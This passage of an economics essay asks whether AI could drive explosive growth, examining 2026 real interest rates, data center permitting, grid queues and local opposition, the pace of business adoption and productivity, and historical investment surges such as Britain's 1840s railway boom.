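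Wachter and Wachter estimate that two extra percentage points of annual growth for 30 years would leave US government debt at about 65% of GDP instead of 120%. Investors would then worry less about default, which could offset 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points of the rise in interest rates. But Andrews and Farboodi found little change in the price of insurance against a US default around the releases.

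*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) finds that yields fall when companies release closed models and rise when they release models that anyone can download. This result better fits the explanations that depend on who gains from AI, because open models probably leave less profit for AI companies' shareholders. If these explanations are right, yields can be low even when investors expect rapid growth, so growth expectations can't be read directly from interest rates.

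### Where real rates stand in late 2026

Real interest rates are much higher now than when Chow and his coauthors first wrote. The usual measure is the yield on Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities (TIPS), US government bonds whose payments rise with consumer prices. The ten-year real yield was 2.91% on December 2, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026). YCharts' *10 Year Real Treasury Rate* (2026) gives 2.36% for mid-July and 2.06% a year earlier, with a long-term average of 0.99%. The 30-year real yield reached 3.02% in August, according to Kotok's *The Scott Bessent Trade* (2026).

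These rates are high by recent standards but are not a sign that investors expect explosive growth. With θ at 1 and impatience at 1%, the Ramsey rule gives a real rate of 3% when consumption grows by 2% a year. If AI caused the whole 0.85-point rise in the ten-year yield since July 2025, that would correspond to a rise of 0.85 points in expected annual growth, or to about an 8% chance that by the mid-2030s people will be either dead or so rich that the bond is worthless to them. The true expectations could be higher if AI also pushes yields down in some of the ways described above.

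But AI may not explain any of the rise. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?*, study the short-term real rate that investors expect five to ten years ahead, which has risen by about one percentage point since 2020. They add up its changes over the three days around each major piece of news. AI releases lowered the rate by 0.23 to 0.35 percentage points in total by the end of 2025, which agrees with Andrews and Farboodi. News about taxes and government spending explains about a fifth of the increase, and Federal Reserve meetings explain none of it. They call the rise a puzzle. Their method misses any gradual change in beliefs about AI between releases, and their data end before the sharp rise in yields in 2026.

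Federal Reserve officials disagree about whether AI will raise or lower interest rates. Fed governor Michael Barr expects AI to raise real rates because companies will want to invest more and households that expect higher wages will save less. Fed chair Kevin Warsh argues that AI lowers production costs and inflation, which would let the Fed keep rates lower.

The economist Robin Brooks, in *Is the AI Buildout Pushing Up Yields?* (2026), compares US saving and investment and concludes that government borrowing contributed far more than AI to the increase in yields in 2026. Companies' borrowing relative to their saving is far below its level in the dot-com boom, while the government's is high by historical standards. Robertson (2026), in *Analysis-AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*, reports that real borrowing costs in major economies reached their highest level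 in more than a decade in August as both governments and AI companies sold more bonds. If AI borrowing is part of the cause, high rates show that companies want to invest, but not necessarily that households expect to be richer.

The sell-offs in AI shares in autumn 2026 are a rough test, and the results are mixed. *The bond market now has an even bigger fear* (MarketWatch, 2026) reports that yields fell sharply when AI shares fell in October. But Brooks found that another sell-off in early November had almost no effect on long-term yields, even though investors were worried about tighter rules for data centers. Yields then rose again on fears that the Federal Reserve would raise interest rates to fight inflation. Neither episode is conclusive, because yields can also fall when frightened investors buy government bonds for safety, whatever they think about future growth.

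## How much do permits, power connections and politics slow construction?

A company that has raised the money for a data center still needs a site, permits, electricity and a building before it can earn anything from its chips. The International Energy Agency estimated in 2025 that a new data center can be running within two to three years, but a new transmission line in a rich country takes four to eight. The data center is therefore often ready before its power supply.

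### From site to operation

A large US data center goes through roughly these steps:

| Step | Rough time | Usual cause of delay |
|---|---|---|
| Land and zoning | A few months, or over a year if residents object | Local politics |
| Environmental permits | Several months to a year | Rules |
| Grid connection | One year to five or more | Rules for the studies, physical supply for lines and substations |
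| Gas turbines and large transformers | Two years or more | Factory capacity |
| Construction | One to two years | Labor and materials |

Many of these steps overlap, so the delays don't simply add up. Suppose zoning and permits take one year, construction takes another 18 months, and the grid connection takes four years from the start. The finished building then stands idle for 18 months until it gets power. A one-year freeze on grid connections would delay the opening by a year. Freezing permits for a year would not delay it, as long as the developer kept its place in the queue for power, and faster permits would not make it open sooner.

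The fastest projects save time mainly by skipping steps. Elon Musk's company xAI says it built the first phase of Colossus 1, the Memphis data center that Anthropic later rented, in 122 days in 2024. An ordinary project takes six to nine times as long. xAI put its chips in an empty factory and ran gas turbines on the site while it waited for more grid power. Few developers can find a suitable empty factory, and by 2025 buyers of large gas turbines faced waits of several years.

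### The queue for power in Texas

The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs most of the state's grid, used to study each connection request separately. More than 1,800 projects, 90% of them data centers, have overwhelmed that process, according to ABC13 Houston's *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data centers* (2026). Together they would need over 474 gigawatts. ERCOT and the data center companies agree that many of these projects will never be built, because they have no financing or no tenant. The size of the queue has also kept ERCOT from forecasting how much power the state will need.

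The shortage of power in Texas is partly physical and partly political. ERCOT now studies projects in batches, and the 250 to 300 projects eligible for the first batch would need about 200 gigawatts, more than twice the Texas grid's record demand. Even if most dropped out, the rest would need many new power plants and lines. ERCOT plans to build very high-voltage lines across much of the state, three of them hundreds of miles long, but landowners along the routes complain that the approval process gives them too little time to take part.

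On August 3, 2026, Governor Greg Abbott ordered ERCOT to audit the data centers in the queue before connecting any more. Developers have to disclose their tax breaks, their electricity and water use, and who owns the project, and ERCOT is supposed to refuse to connect any project that fails. Walton (2026), in *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause*, reported that ERCOT delayed its first batch review as a result. Weber (2026), in *ERCOT to survey more than 400 data centers*, reported that the audit then grew to cover more than 400 data centers.

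The order probably delayed serious developers by months rather than years. ERCOT aimed to finish the audit by December (Walton (2026), in *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor's data center audit by December*), and in mid-August it still expected to complete the first batch study by its original deadline of April 2027. By November 18, the state's environmental regulators were reviewing data center permits again (Rains (2026), in *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*).

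The research firm BNEF warned that the audit could delay 49.8 gigawatts of data centers and cost projects up to $15 billion (Patel 2026, *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*). That is about $300 million per gigawatt, or 2% to 3% of what Dario Amodei says a gigawatt of compute costs each year. At least 43 companies building data centers publicly supported Governor Abbott's approach. They may have wanted to please him, but developers with money and a tenant also gain if the audit removes speculative projects from the queue.

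### How much construction has local opposition stopped?

Residents object to data centers over electricity bills, water supplies, noise and land use. Data Center Watch, a project of the security firm 10a Labs, found that 20 projects worth about $100 billion were delayed or canceled in the second quarter of 2025, according to S&P Global. That was more than it had found in the previous two years combined.

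Opposition then spread quickly. The number of active opposition groups rose from 396 at the end of 2025 to 833, according to Fortune (2026). Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) counts at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, that opponents blocked or delayed in the first quarter of 2026. In the second quarter, the total fell to 45 projects worth $68 billion (TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026)).

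Community opposition stopped 16 data center projects in the third quarter of 2026, up from seven a year earlier, according to the climate company Relae (cited in Johnson, *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled*, 2026). *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) puts the investment halted that quarter at $64 billion, but *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (Heatmap News, 2026) gives about twice as much, $130 billion, and at least $260 billion for the first nine months of the year. Heatmap also finds that opponents defeated about half of the projects they fought in 2026, and that projects worth roughly $1 trillion face serious opposition.

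Heatmap News compares the $260 billion with the more than $800 billion that the largest technology companies expect to spend in 2026. The comparison is rough, because developers usually spend a project's announced cost over several years. The $260 billion is probably also too low, since only about 60% of projects disclose their cost.

Anthropic's suppliers and landlords borrowed roughly $45 billion per gigawatt for chips and buildings. At that price, the $260 billion in canceled projects would have paid for about 6 gigawatts. If the announced costs cover only the buildings, it would have paid for about 25 gigawatts. Amodei estimated that the whole industry was building 10 to 15 gigawatts in 2026, so the canceled projects amount to somewhere between half a year and two years of construction.

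The actual loss is smaller than the canceled total, because some of these projects would have failed anyway. The Texas queue shows that developers propose far more than they can finance. For the projects that would have failed, local opposition may have been only the final reason to give up.

### Moratoria and the November ballots

In July 2026, New York became the first state to impose a moratorium on large new data centers. Governor Kathy Hochul's order pauses state environmental permits for up to a year while officials write rules on electricity costs and the environment, according to the press release in WebWire's *First Statewide Moratorium on New Hyperscale Data Centers*. Earlier that year, Maine had fallen one House vote short of imposing a ban. By the end of March, legislators in 14 states had introduced moratorium proposals, with support from both parties.

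Local restrictions range from short pauses to permanent bans. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) lists an 18-month moratorium in Santa Fe County, New Mexico, and a moratorium through 2031 in Independence County, Arkansas. DCD's *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit* notes that Loudoun County, Virginia, home to the world's largest cluster of data centers, voted in September to pause new applications.

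On November 3, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures on data centers, according to a CNBC count quoted in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (Political Wire, 2026). The industry lost 40 of them. CNBC describes all 41 as restrictions, but *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) shows that 13 asked voters to support data centers or allow them at particular sites.

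| Result | Number of measures |
|---|---|
| Approved a full ban | 5 |
| Approved a partial ban | 12 |
| Approved a six-month moratorium | 3 |
| Approved zoning rules, a voter approval requirement or financial guarantees | 5 |
| Approved a non-binding statement of opposition | 2 |
| Rejected rezoning or other steps toward building at specific sites | 6 |
| Rejected a non-binding statement of support | 7 |
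| Rejected a review requirement (the industry's only win) | 1 |

*Based on Ballotpedia's count.*

The votes were also concentrated in Ohio, which had 21 of the measures, and Illinois, which had seven (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). All seven in Illinois were non-binding. Some of Ohio's partial bans apply only to data centers that use more than 25 megawatts, but nearly any site built for large-scale AI uses more than that.

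A result of 40 to 1 overstates how hostile the country is, because these questions mostly reach the ballot where opponents have already organized. The United States has tens of thousands of local governments, and a developer needs only some of them to agree. But opposition extends beyond the towns that voted. In an October poll by Bowling Green State University, 71% of Ohioans supported a temporary ban on new data centers. Ohio already has more than 200, so most of these people were already familiar with them.

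### Did the blocked projects move elsewhere?

A canceled project reduces total capacity only if the developer doesn't build somewhere else. Most of the investment is easy to move, because chips account for about three-quarters of the $45 billion per gigawatt in Anthropic's financing, and a company can install them at any site with enough power and cooling. But a developer can't move the land, the permits or its place in the queue for electricity, so losing a site after a year of preparation may set it back a year even if it keeps most of its money.

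Moving a project is also getting harder because communities now restrict data centers before developers arrive. Superior, Wisconsin, adopted a one-year moratorium after Google proposed a $2 billion data center in neighboring Hermantown, Minnesota. Harpersville, Alabama, adopted a six-month moratorium after developers approached nearby towns, though it had received no proposal. If this continues, a ban in one place will make bans more likely in the next, and the number of available sites will fall faster than the number of canceled projects suggests.

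So far, the cancellations haven't reduced total spending. The four biggest spenders together raised their spending plans during 2026, even though the third quarter was the worst yet for canceled projects by Heatmap's count. But higher spending doesn't prove that capacity grew on schedule. Chip prices rose during the year, and late deliveries led Microsoft to trim its plans.

It's also too early to see most of the effect of opposition. A data center takes two to three years to build, so the ones that opened in 2026 mostly got their sites in 2023 or 2024, before opposition became widespread. The projects that opponents stopped in 2026 would have opened around 2028 or 2029, so any gap they leave will appear then.

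The delay caused by such a gap depends on how fast the industry is growing. Suppose local opposition permanently left the world with a quarter less compute than it would otherwise have had. If compute tripled every year, as Amodei estimated in early 2026, the industry would be about three months behind. If it grew by 14% a year, the industry would be more than two years behind. In both cases, growth would return to its earlier rate once opposition stopped getting worse. A permanent increase in construction time, by contrast, would lower the maximum growth rate. Even with a two-year lag for buildings, though, that rate stayed well above the explosive threshold in Binder's estimates.

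### Could regulation prevent explosive growth?

Erdil and Besiroglu consider three kinds of regulation that could slow growth from AI: limits on large training runs, bans on using AI for certain work, and copyright rules that keep developers from using data. They think regulation could prevent explosive growth, but that this would generally require lasting coordination among the world's governments. They judge such coordination unlikely because AI would be so valuable economically and militarily. They think AI regulation will probably resemble nuclear arms control, which slowed the spread of nuclear weapons but did not stop it. They consider nuclear power regulation a poorer comparison, because governments gave up much less by restricting nuclear power than they would by restricting AI.

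The events of 2026 look more like the history of nuclear power. Towns, counties and states restricted data centers without coordinating, mostly for reasons unrelated to what AI can do. This supports Erdil and Besiroglu's own point that AI's large physical footprint makes it easier to regulate.

They expect that advantage to fade because developers keep finding ways to train AI with less computing. They cite estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance halves every 9 to 16 months, which would cut it tenfold in about two and a half to four and a half years. A government trying to enforce a limit would then need ever more surveillance. This argument is strong for training but weaker for economic growth, because an economy that doubles every year or two has to build huge numbers of power plants, mines and factories, which a government could find without much surveillance.

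Their main historical example is England, which banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers during the Industrial Revolution. From the 1780s to the 1840s, people smuggled out machines, blueprints and workers anyway, and England eventually repealed the bans. This suggests that a leading country can't easily keep a valuable technology to itself. It doesn't show whether countries can agree to restrain themselves, because England used the machines freely at home.

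Binder argues most directly that restrictions would push construction elsewhere. He writes that if one US state bans robots, construction moves to the next, and the states that allow it collect the profits. If the United States holds back and China doesn't, China ends up with a far larger industrial base. Even if both held back, they would have to stop every other country from importing or developing robots and AI, and the temptation to defect would remain. According to Forethought, a research group that interviewed him, Binder expects output to double roughly every year even under heavy regulation.

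Even one fairly small country that doesn't restrict growth could eventually raise world growth a lot. Suppose countries producing 95% of world output regulate and keep growing by 3% a year, while a country producing the other 5% doesn't and grows by 30%. World growth is 4.4% at first, 7% after five years and 12% after ten. Regulation in most of the world could therefore slow growth for a long time, but to keep world growth near its historical rate for decades, governments would have to prevent even a fairly small country from opting out.

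### Chips and power limit relocation

The holdout in this example needs chips, which today come from very few suppliers. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and one Dutch company makes the machines that print the finest patterns on them. A few governments acting together could cut off nearly everyone else. They might also restrict access to the AI itself, and Binder mentions that the US government temporarily placed export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 a few days after its release.

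As long as chip production stays this concentrated, stopping explosive growth might take an agreement among only a handful of countries rather than the whole world. This is an important qualification to both arguments, but it has two weaknesses. The countries that control the chip supply are also among those with the most to gain from using chips. And China, which already has a large industrial base, is trying to build a chip industry that doesn't depend on foreign suppliers.

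Concentrated chip supply does not stop data center construction from moving elsewhere when governments restrict only buildings. If a US county bans data centers but chip companies keep selling to everyone, the chips go to other places. Nearly all the restrictions of 2026 applied only to buildings.

Electricity is a stronger obstacle to moving, at least for the first decade. Amodei projects about 300 gigawatts for the industry in 2029, roughly three times the record demand on the Texas grid. A small country with 10 gigawatts of generating capacity might welcome everyone the larger countries turned away. Even if its capacity grew as fast as Binder's fully automated economy, doubling in about four years and then about every two, it would need almost 12 years to reach 300 gigawatts. It could go faster by importing generators and solar panels, but only if other countries would sell them.

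Relocation therefore works best between places that already have large grids. A developer can move from Ohio to another large state with a delay of a year or two, but an entire industry can't quickly move from the United States to a small country. So the policies of the largest economies matter much more in the first years than Binder's phrase "almost anywhere" suggests. His argument is much stronger over several decades, because a permissive country would have time to build the grid and the factories.

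### Would authoritarian governments have an advantage?

In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill discuss whether authoritarian countries might have a structural advantage in rapid industrial growth. Such a country could build the most factories using AI that can do all human work, even if another country developed that AI first.

An authoritarian government can overrule residents who object to a power line, and it can force people to consume less so that more output goes into new capital. Denain and Rivière found that China already builds humanoid robot factories much faster than Western countries do.

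But a government that can overrule objections to construction can also block it. A ruler who feared mass unemployment, or feared a rival who controlled the robots, could stop automation without facing a court or an election. Private investors also have less reason to build where the government might seize what they own, which slows growth sharply in Hanson's model. An authoritarian state could avoid this problem by investing directly, though it would then bear all the losses from badly chosen projects.

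Democracies can also act quickly when a single official has the authority. Abbott paused new connections across Texas with one letter, and Hochul stopped state permits in New York with one order. A governor or a national government could use similar powers to approve projects over local objections. Voters might accept this if they felt threatened by a foreign rival, as they accepted rapid construction in wartime. But the November ballots suggest that most of those who had a say in 2026 did not see a comparable need.

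## Does slow adoption lower the return on new capital?

A data center that has permits, power and chips still earns money only when customers use it. If companies, professions and regulators take years to adopt AI, new capital earns less at first, and investors have reason to build less. Most economists who expect explosive growth think slow adoption would only delay it, while many skeptics think slow adoption could prevent it entirely.

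### How adoption affects investment

Capital loses value while it sits idle. With Wachter and Wachter's values for AI capital (25% depreciation and a 15% required return), an investment loses about a third of its value if customers arrive a year late and it earns nothing until then. If they arrive two years late, it loses more than half. A power plant with 5% depreciation and an 8% required return would lose only 12% after one year and 23% after two, so slow adoption discourages investment in chips much more than in long-lived assets.

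Investors who expect slow adoption can build later. If they do, the amount of AI capital they want depends on how much work customers are ready to hand over. Their demand for capital can still grow quickly while adoption spreads. If use rises from 5% to 50% of its potential over 20 years, the capital needed to serve it grows by about 12% a year.

Compute was scarce in 2026, so weak demand wasn't the main limit on AI investment. But faster adoption would have raised returns further, and Amodei held back from ordering more compute mainly because he was unsure when customers would arrive.

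### Why adoption takes time

In his interview with Patel, Amodei said that when a large company buys Claude Code, its legal department has to approve it, the tool has to pass security and compliance checks, and managers have to plan how to introduce it to perhaps 3,000 developers. Large companies therefore start using it many months after individual programmers and start-ups do, though he said they still adopt it much faster than they usually adopt new technology.

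Companies also have to reorganize before they get the full benefit of AI. Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, note that a 10% improvement in one task may not raise a company's output by 10% if something else limits production. Programmers who write code twice as fast won't release more software if the team that tests it is already overworked.

Licensing and liability can keep people in the process even when AI does most of the work. A hospital that might have to pay damages for an AI system's mistakes may want a doctor to check every case. If checking takes five minutes and the doctor used to spend fifteen on each case, AI can at most triple the number of patients per doctor. More chips can't raise that limit unless the rules or the hospital's practices change.

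Drug trials cause a different kind of delay. Suppose discovering a drug takes four years and testing it takes six. AI that made discovery instant would cut the total from ten years to six. At a required return of 15%, a dollar of profit six years away is worth 43 cents today, which makes the research less attractive. But many drugs can go through trials at the same time if there are enough patients and hospitals, so the number of new drugs could still rise sharply after six years.

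### Factory electrification

The economic historian Paul David used the history of electricity to explain why computers had done so little for productivity by 1990. New York and London had power stations by 1881, but according to History News Network, an observer in 1900 would have seen little evidence that electricity was making business more efficient. According to David's *The Dynamo & the Computer* (1990), electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in US factories in 1899. Their share took roughly two more decades to pass half, and the large gains in manufacturing productivity came only in the early 1920s.

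A steam-powered factory had one engine that drove every machine through shafts and belts. Owners stacked the floors and arranged the work to suit the engine. Many first replaced it with a large electric motor and changed nothing else, which gained them little. The big improvement came when engineers gave each machine its own motor and designed the factory around the flow of work.

Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, finds that machines with their own electric motors produced more per unit of capital as well as per unit of labor, which means a higher output-capital ratio in the accumulation rule. The return on electric motors was therefore lowest when the technology was new, and it rose once factories had changed to suit it.

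One reason for the delay was that the old factories still worked, so replacing them early would have been wasteful. This obstacle matters less in a fast-growing economy, where most factories are new and can be designed around the new technology. With 5% depreciation, about two-thirds of the capital in an economy growing by 3% a year is more than five years old, compared with about a fifth at 30% growth.

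### The productivity J-curve

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018) argue in *The Productivity J-Curve* that reorganization also distorts the statistics. Training workers and redesigning jobs are investments, but official figures mostly don't count them as output.

Suppose a company has 100 employees who each make goods worth $100,000 a year. For two years, ten of them stop making goods and redesign the company's work around AI. The ten then return to production, and the new methods raise the company's output to 4% above its original level.

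| Year | Goods produced | Unmeasured investment | Measured output per employee | Actual output per employee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | $10.0 million | – | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| 1 | $9.0 million | $1.0 million | $90,000 | $100,000 |
| 2 | $9.0 million | $1.0 million | $90,000 | $100,000 |
| 3 | $10.4 million | – | $104,000 | $104,000 |

*Invented figures.*

Measured productivity falls by 10% in the first year, although the company produces as much as before. In the third year, measured productivity jumps by almost 16%, but the actual gain is 4%. A graph of measured productivity therefore dips and then rises, a bit like the letter J.

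For a whole economy, the error in one year is

understated growth = U × S × (growth of investment − growth of capital)

Here U is the unmeasured investment that accompanies each dollar of measured investment, and S is measured investment as a share of output. For example, if S is 2% and U is 2, and AI investment grows by 80% while the stock of AI capital grows by 70%, the statistics understate productivity growth by 0.4 percentage points. They overstate it once investment grows more slowly than the stock.

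Customers have to pay for the reorganization even though the statistics leave it out. If a dollar of AI equipment brings in 90 cents a year but needs two dollars of reorganization to be useful, the return before depreciation is 30% instead of 90%.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2021) estimate that counting unmeasured investment in computer hardware and software would have made US productivity 15.9% higher than the official figure by the end of 2017. They find a much smaller effect for AI. For AI investment to explain the slowdown in US growth by 2017, each dollar of it would have needed to come with $2.70 to $4.10 of unmeasured investment. In the 2018 version of their paper, they considered this plausible for 2017 but not for earlier years, when companies spent far less on AI.

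"The Productivity J-Curve" infers unmeasured investment from share prices. If a company's market value rises by more than the company has invested, the paper treats the difference as hidden capital. But the extra value could also come from monopoly profits or a bubble. Weak productivity during an investment boom is therefore consistent with a J-curve, but also with a technology that isn't worth what companies are paying for it.

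### How widely do businesses use AI?

Estimates of adoption vary because surveys ask different people different questions. The US Census Bureau asks businesses whether they used AI for any business function in the past two weeks. The share answering yes rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Willison (2026) calculates in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* that the share among businesses with at least 250 employees averaged 40.7% over the latest six surveys.

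Other sources give higher figures than the Census. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) uses payment data and reports that more than half of businesses paid for AI in September. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of their companies used AI. Part of the gap arises because the Census figure counts all businesses equally, regardless of size. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) finds that the share rises from 18% to 32% when larger employers are given more weight.

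Most companies that use AI use it for only a few things. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), who ran the Census study, report that 57% of these businesses use it in three or fewer functions. Two-thirds use it only to help people with tasks, and only 2% of businesses report that it has reduced employment. These figures could be somewhat off because only about 10% of the businesses the Census Bureau contacted responded, but other studies also find limited use. Executives in the four-country survey use AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) finds that in most occupations and tasks, fewer than half of workers use it.

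Some large companies are adopting AI faster. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui 2026), a survey by the consulting firm McKinsey, reports that 40% of respondents at large organizations are expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organizations the share stayed at 22%. Anthropic's revenue grew ninefold in the first ten months of 2026, far faster than the number of businesses using AI, so its existing customers were probably using much more AI.

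### Has productivity risen?

US labor productivity rose at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since 2020, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Quarterly growth varies a lot, however. Over the past year productivity rose 2.4%, close to its average of 2.2% since 1947. It has grown by 2.3% a year since late 2019, up from 1.5% in the previous business cycle.

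Economists disagree about how much of this improvement comes from AI. In the Federal Reserve staff paper *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026), Carollo, Crane and colleagues conclude that AI has had a small effect on aggregate productivity so far and that most of the pickup began before generative AI spread. In *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* (2026), Alex Imas argues that revised data had begun to show gains from AI by March. The executives' answers fit the Fed paper better, since nine in ten reported that AI had no effect on productivity at their companies over the past three years.

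Manufacturing productivity has grown by only 0.3% a year since late 2019, and it fell slightly over the past year. This is a poor sign for rapid capital accumulation, because manufacturers make most of the equipment an expansion would need.

### Acemoglu's estimate

Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would raise total factor productivity, the output from a given amount of labor and capital, by at most 0.66% over ten years. He multiplied the 4.6% of work that companies would find it profitable to hand to AI in that time by an average cost saving of about 14%. Wachter and Wachter compared his estimate with their own results.

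The result of this calculation depends mostly on the 4.6% figure. Acemoglu reached it by starting from an estimate that AI could affect about 20% of tasks, then assuming that companies would find it worthwhile to automate 23% of those. The 20% was based on the language models of 2023, and the 23% came from a study of computer vision. His estimate is therefore a forecast of the economic effects of AI similar to that of 2023.

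AI has since improved a great deal. Soto and colleagues cite measurements showing that the length of software tasks AI can complete has been doubling every several months. If companies found it profitable to automate the full 20% of tasks, Acemoglu's formula would give a gain of 2.9%. Doubling the cost saving as well would raise the gain to 5.8%, or only about 0.6% a year. The formula produces a large gain only if AI can do far more than a fifth of tasks, and it becomes unreliable for changes that large.

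The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expect AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, about twice the gain Acemoglu predicted for a decade. They may be too optimistic, given how little gain they have seen so far. But unless AI progress stops, Acemoglu's estimate is probably too low.

### Would adoption delay growth or limit it?

In 2023, the economist Matt Clancy and Tamay Besiroglu debated how much growth would follow from AI that can do most or all human work. In *The Great Inflection?*, they define explosive growth as at least ten times the growth rate of the past century, or about 20% a year, for at least a decade. Besiroglu put the odds of such growth at 65%, and Clancy put them at 10% to 20%.

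Clancy pointed out that US growth has stayed at about 2% a year through a century of automation. He explained this with a model in which inventing new technology requires many tasks, and each task takes 1% more work every year because discoveries get harder. If machines take over 1% of the tasks each year and the freed workers move to the rest, the two effects cancel out and growth stays at 2%. Growth would become explosive only if automation were much faster or complete.

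Clancy expected "a billion little bottlenecks" to prevent that. Some work needs robots or scarce materials. Crops take time to grow and experiments take time to run. Licensing rules protect many professions, and audiences may prefer human performers. Some uses of AI, such as competing advertising campaigns, may add little to output. He didn't think any single obstacle would be enough. But the products of industries without obstacles would become cheap, and those industries would shrink as a share of the economy, so the slow industries would determine overall growth.

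Besiroglu replied that past automation replaced small parts of production and required expensive changes elsewhere. AI that could do everything a person can would instead take over many tasks at once. If experiments were slow, he argued, companies could run many in parallel. Bottlenecks might also make the eventual acceleration more sudden, because automating the last difficult tasks would release the gains that had built up elsewhere. Clancy considered many of these answers speculative.

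Much of their disagreement is about timing. Besiroglu argued that automation could raise output tenfold or a hundredfold even if AI never learned to do a quarter of all tasks. The table compares the growth this would add with the growth from a gain of only 50%.

| Total gain in output | Over 10 years | Over 20 years | Over 50 years | Over 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.1% | 2.0% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
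| Tenfold | 26% | 12% | 4.7% | 2.3% |
| Hundredfold | 58% | 26% | 9.6% | 4.7% |

*Growth added per year.*

If the total gain is tenfold, an adoption period as long as electrification's would prevent explosive growth but still add about 12 percentage points to annual growth over two decades. Growth would stay near its historical rate only if adoption took about a century or the total gain were much smaller than Besiroglu expects.

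The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect adoption to take decades. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between inventing AI methods, building useful products and getting organizations to change how they work. Faster invention doesn't speed up organizational change by the same amount. They argue that adoption is especially slow where mistakes are dangerous, because a system that performs well in tests can fail in practice. Their argument is strongest for AI that people have to supervise and weaker for AI that could plan and carry out the reorganization itself, which they doubt will arrive soon.

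Patel thinks people often blame slow adoption for what are really weaknesses in AI. He told Amodei that companies hire people all the time, even though new employees take months to learn the job and some turn out to be bad hires. An AI worker could read all of a company's documents in minutes, and the company could copy one that had already worked well. Amodei still expected company approvals and staff training to take time.

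Patel is convincing about how quickly companies could start using capable AI workers, but says less about how quickly they would get the full benefit. Replacing employees one at a time may bring only part of that benefit, like replacing a factory's steam engine with an electric motor but leaving the belts in place. Hiring also depends on laws and habits that took a long time to develop. For example, a licensed engineer can lose their license after a serious mistake, but AI systems don't yet face an equivalent penalty.

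The effect of slow adoption on capital growth depends on where adoption is slow. Strict licensing in medicine and law could hold down total output for decades without preventing automated mines, steel mills and robot factories from expanding. A company that owned all three could use AI in each without waiting for outside customers to change. But AI use is currently lowest in production, distribution and purchasing, according to Bonney and colleagues. This is probably because few robots can do the physical work yet, so adoption in these industries may depend more on better robots than on managers' willingness to use them.

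## How fast has capital grown in past investment surges?

The fastest growth in income per person that any sizable economy has kept up for decades is about 8% to 10% a year. According to Wachter and Wachter, income per person rose tenfold in Japan from 1945 to 1970, thirteenfold in South Korea from 1960 to 1990, and tenfold in China from 1990 to 2020. Those rates are four or five times the usual rate in rich countries but far below the 30% a year that counts as explosive. These countries could copy existing technology from elsewhere, and Japan started from wartime ruins.

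Capital in a single industry can grow much faster than that. The table compares four investment surges with the AI build-out.

| Surge | Investment as a share of output | Growth of the capital being built | Growth of all capital | Who bore most of the losses | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British railways, 1843–50 | 7.3% at the peak | 20% a year, 43% in the fastest year | – | Shareholders | Low profits |
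| US war factories, 1940–45 | About 3% on average | From almost nothing | 3% to 4% a year | Taxpayers | Victory |
| China, 2002–19 | 46.6% at the peak (all investment) | – | About 11% to 14% a year | Households, through low consumption | Slow decline after 2011 |
| US telecoms, 1997–2000 | 1.2% to 1.5% at the peak | – | – | Shareholders and lenders | Bankruptcies |
| AI, since 2024 | 2.4% in 2026 | About 59% in 2026 | Adds less than 1 point | – | Still growing |

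*Some growth rates are estimates, explained below. Dashes mark missing data.*

### British railways in the 1840s

In 1843, Britain invested about 6% of its output, and £5 million of that went into railways. By 1847, it invested almost 15%, and half of that, £44 million, went into railways. Odlyzko (2010) calculates in *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* that railway investment at the 1847 share of output would have been about $1.1 trillion in the US in 2009. Other investment doubled over those four years, while wholesale prices rose by only about a fifth, so the railways don't seem to have deprived the rest of the economy of capital.

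The total that investors had put into British railways grew by 43% in 1846, 32% in 1847 and 22% in 1848. The effect on the country's whole capital stock was much smaller. If that stock was worth about three times yearly output, raising investment from 6% to 15% of output added about three percentage points to the capital stock's annual growth.

In Britain's railway boom of the 1840s, investors' confidence changed before institutions did. Parliament had already been giving railway companies the permission they needed to force landowners to sell. Good harvests then made the country more prosperous, and a few lines paid dividends of 10% when government bonds paid about 3%. Investors also remembered a smaller railway boom in the 1830s, which had crashed but later paid off. Parliament approved 91 miles of railway in 1843, 805 in 1844 and 4,538 in 1846. Almost all the money came from private individuals,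 whereas in other countries governments helped to pay for railways.

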